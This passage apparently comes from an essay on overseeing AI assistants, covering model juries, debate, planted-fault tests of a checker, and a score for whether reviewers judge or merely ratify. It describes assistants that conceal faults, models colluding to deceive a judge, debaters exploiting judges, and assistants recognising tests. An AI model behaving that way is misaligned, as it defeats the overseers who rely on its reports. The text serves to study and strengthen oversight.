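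Most tasks have no such checker because nobody can state exactly what counts as success. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts a list of names, with a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The overseer must also require the output to contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times. A hospital's record system might need thousands of such conditions, and a proof will not reveal that one is missing. Nobody has formally defined what makes a letter to a bereaved customer kind or a choice between job applicants fair. A proof also cannot establish facts about the world, such as whether a bank account belongs to the supplier named on an invoice.

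An AI can draft the conditions, but someone has to judge whether the draft matches what they want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the better judges of their own preferences, which also change. An AI may become very good at predicting those preferences, but it would still need to ask when a situation is new. People therefore still have to state what they want, though this takes far fewer words than the work it governs.

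### Who oversees the assistant

Outside mathematics, an assistant that chooses what the overseer sees can miss or conceal a fault, leaving the overseer unable to judge it. A second assistant could check the first, but someone would then have to check the second.

One response is to use several models, on the assumption that they will make different mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, three judges that were each right 89.5 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority about 97 per cent of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small AI models as judges of whether answers were correct, the best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time and the best jury of three 89.61 per cent. The best judges shared most of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a grading model was confidently wrong, and found that the median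 verdict of three other language models repeated the error in 82 of them. These cases were chosen because they were errors, so they do not show how often juries fail in general, but they do show that different models can make the same mistake. Models learn from much of the same text, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people and AI may also agree because they rely on the same literature and assumptions.

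Another reply is to give the assistants opposing goals, as in debate, so that each gains by exposing the other. This assumes that they will compete, but Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Training can also teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of finding the truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters on an AI judge's verdicts. It found that debate reduced cheating, but concluded that exploiting the judge is the default outcome unless something restricts the debaters. Limiting arguments to 150 words prevented this exploitation, but may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error.

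The strongest reply is to measure how often the assistant fails, because people who can establish one checker's failure rate do not need an endless chain of checkers. Suppose an overseer wants to be confident that fewer than one in 100,000 approved actions is faulty. Random sampling would require about 300,000 checks with no faults found, or 12 working years at five minutes each. The overseer could instead check 2,995 of the agent's actions before the assistant filters them, then plant 299 faults for the assistant to find. If the actions contain no faults and the assistant catches every planted one, the agent probably makes fewer than one error in 1,000 actions and the assistant probably misses fewer than one fault in 100. Together, these rates give the same limit of one in 100,000, with slightly less confidence, after about seven weeks of checking.

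This works only if the planted faults are as easy to catch as the real ones. McAleese and colleagues warn that the bugs their contractors planted differed considerably from the errors models make naturally. As with the reliability tests and planted errors described earlier, an assistant might recognise a test, each new version has to be measured again, and the result provides little information about faults nobody thought to plant.

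### Judging and ratifying

Even with a reliable assistant, it can be unclear what the overseer contributes. Overseers are judging with the assistant's help if their verdict depends on the quality of the work. If it depends on the assistant's recommendation instead, they are only approving that recommendation, though they may read the same summary and sign the same form. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a person who is "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a person involved.

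The two can be told apart by keeping the recommendation the same and changing the work. An organisation would mix test cases into a reviewer's ordinary queue, all with a recommendation to approve. Some would be sound and others would contain a serious fault. The score is:

J = P(reject | faulty, assistant approves) − P(reject | sound, assistant approves)

A reviewer who rejects 70 per cent of the faulty cases and 5 per cent of the sound ones scores 65 percentage points. One who rejects 6 per cent of the faulty cases and 5 per cent of the sound ones scores 1 point, and is ratifying. One who rejects half of each scores zero. This reviewer often goes against the assistant, so they are not ratifying, but they are not judging the work either.

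The COVID-19 experiment allows a rough version of this comparison. When a single adviser disagreed with a judge's first answer, judges switched to the adviser's answer 74.7 per cent of the time if the adviser was right and 50.7 per cent if it was wrong. The 24-point difference suggests that judges evaluated the advice, but weakly, since they gave up a correct answer about half the time when the adviser was wrong. The comparison is rough because the two groups started with different answers and may have faced claims of different difficulty.

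A reviewer can pass the test without improving the result. People who checked hotel reviews with AI help may have used their own judgement, yet together they and the AI did worse than the AI alone. The organisation should therefore also compare the assistant's decisions with the final ones on the same cases, counting serious errors separately from trivial ones.

The test has to resemble ordinary work. Reviewers should have their usual time and workload, and faulty cases should be rare, because people search harder when they expect to find something. Keeping faults rare makes the test slow. If planted faults were one case in 100, a reviewer who handled 50 cases a day would need about 12 weeks to see 30 of them. Some faults should be of kinds that nobody has warned the reviewer about. The system must block every planted action, even if the reviewer approves it.

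If reviewers turn out to be just approving the assistant's verdicts, the organisation can change what they see before it replaces them. It could show them the evidence without the verdict, as in the fact-checking experiment, or ask them to decide before they see the assistant's decision. Jain and colleagues cite research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. If the score stays near zero after that, the assistant is making the decisions, and the organisation should record and test it as the decision-maker.
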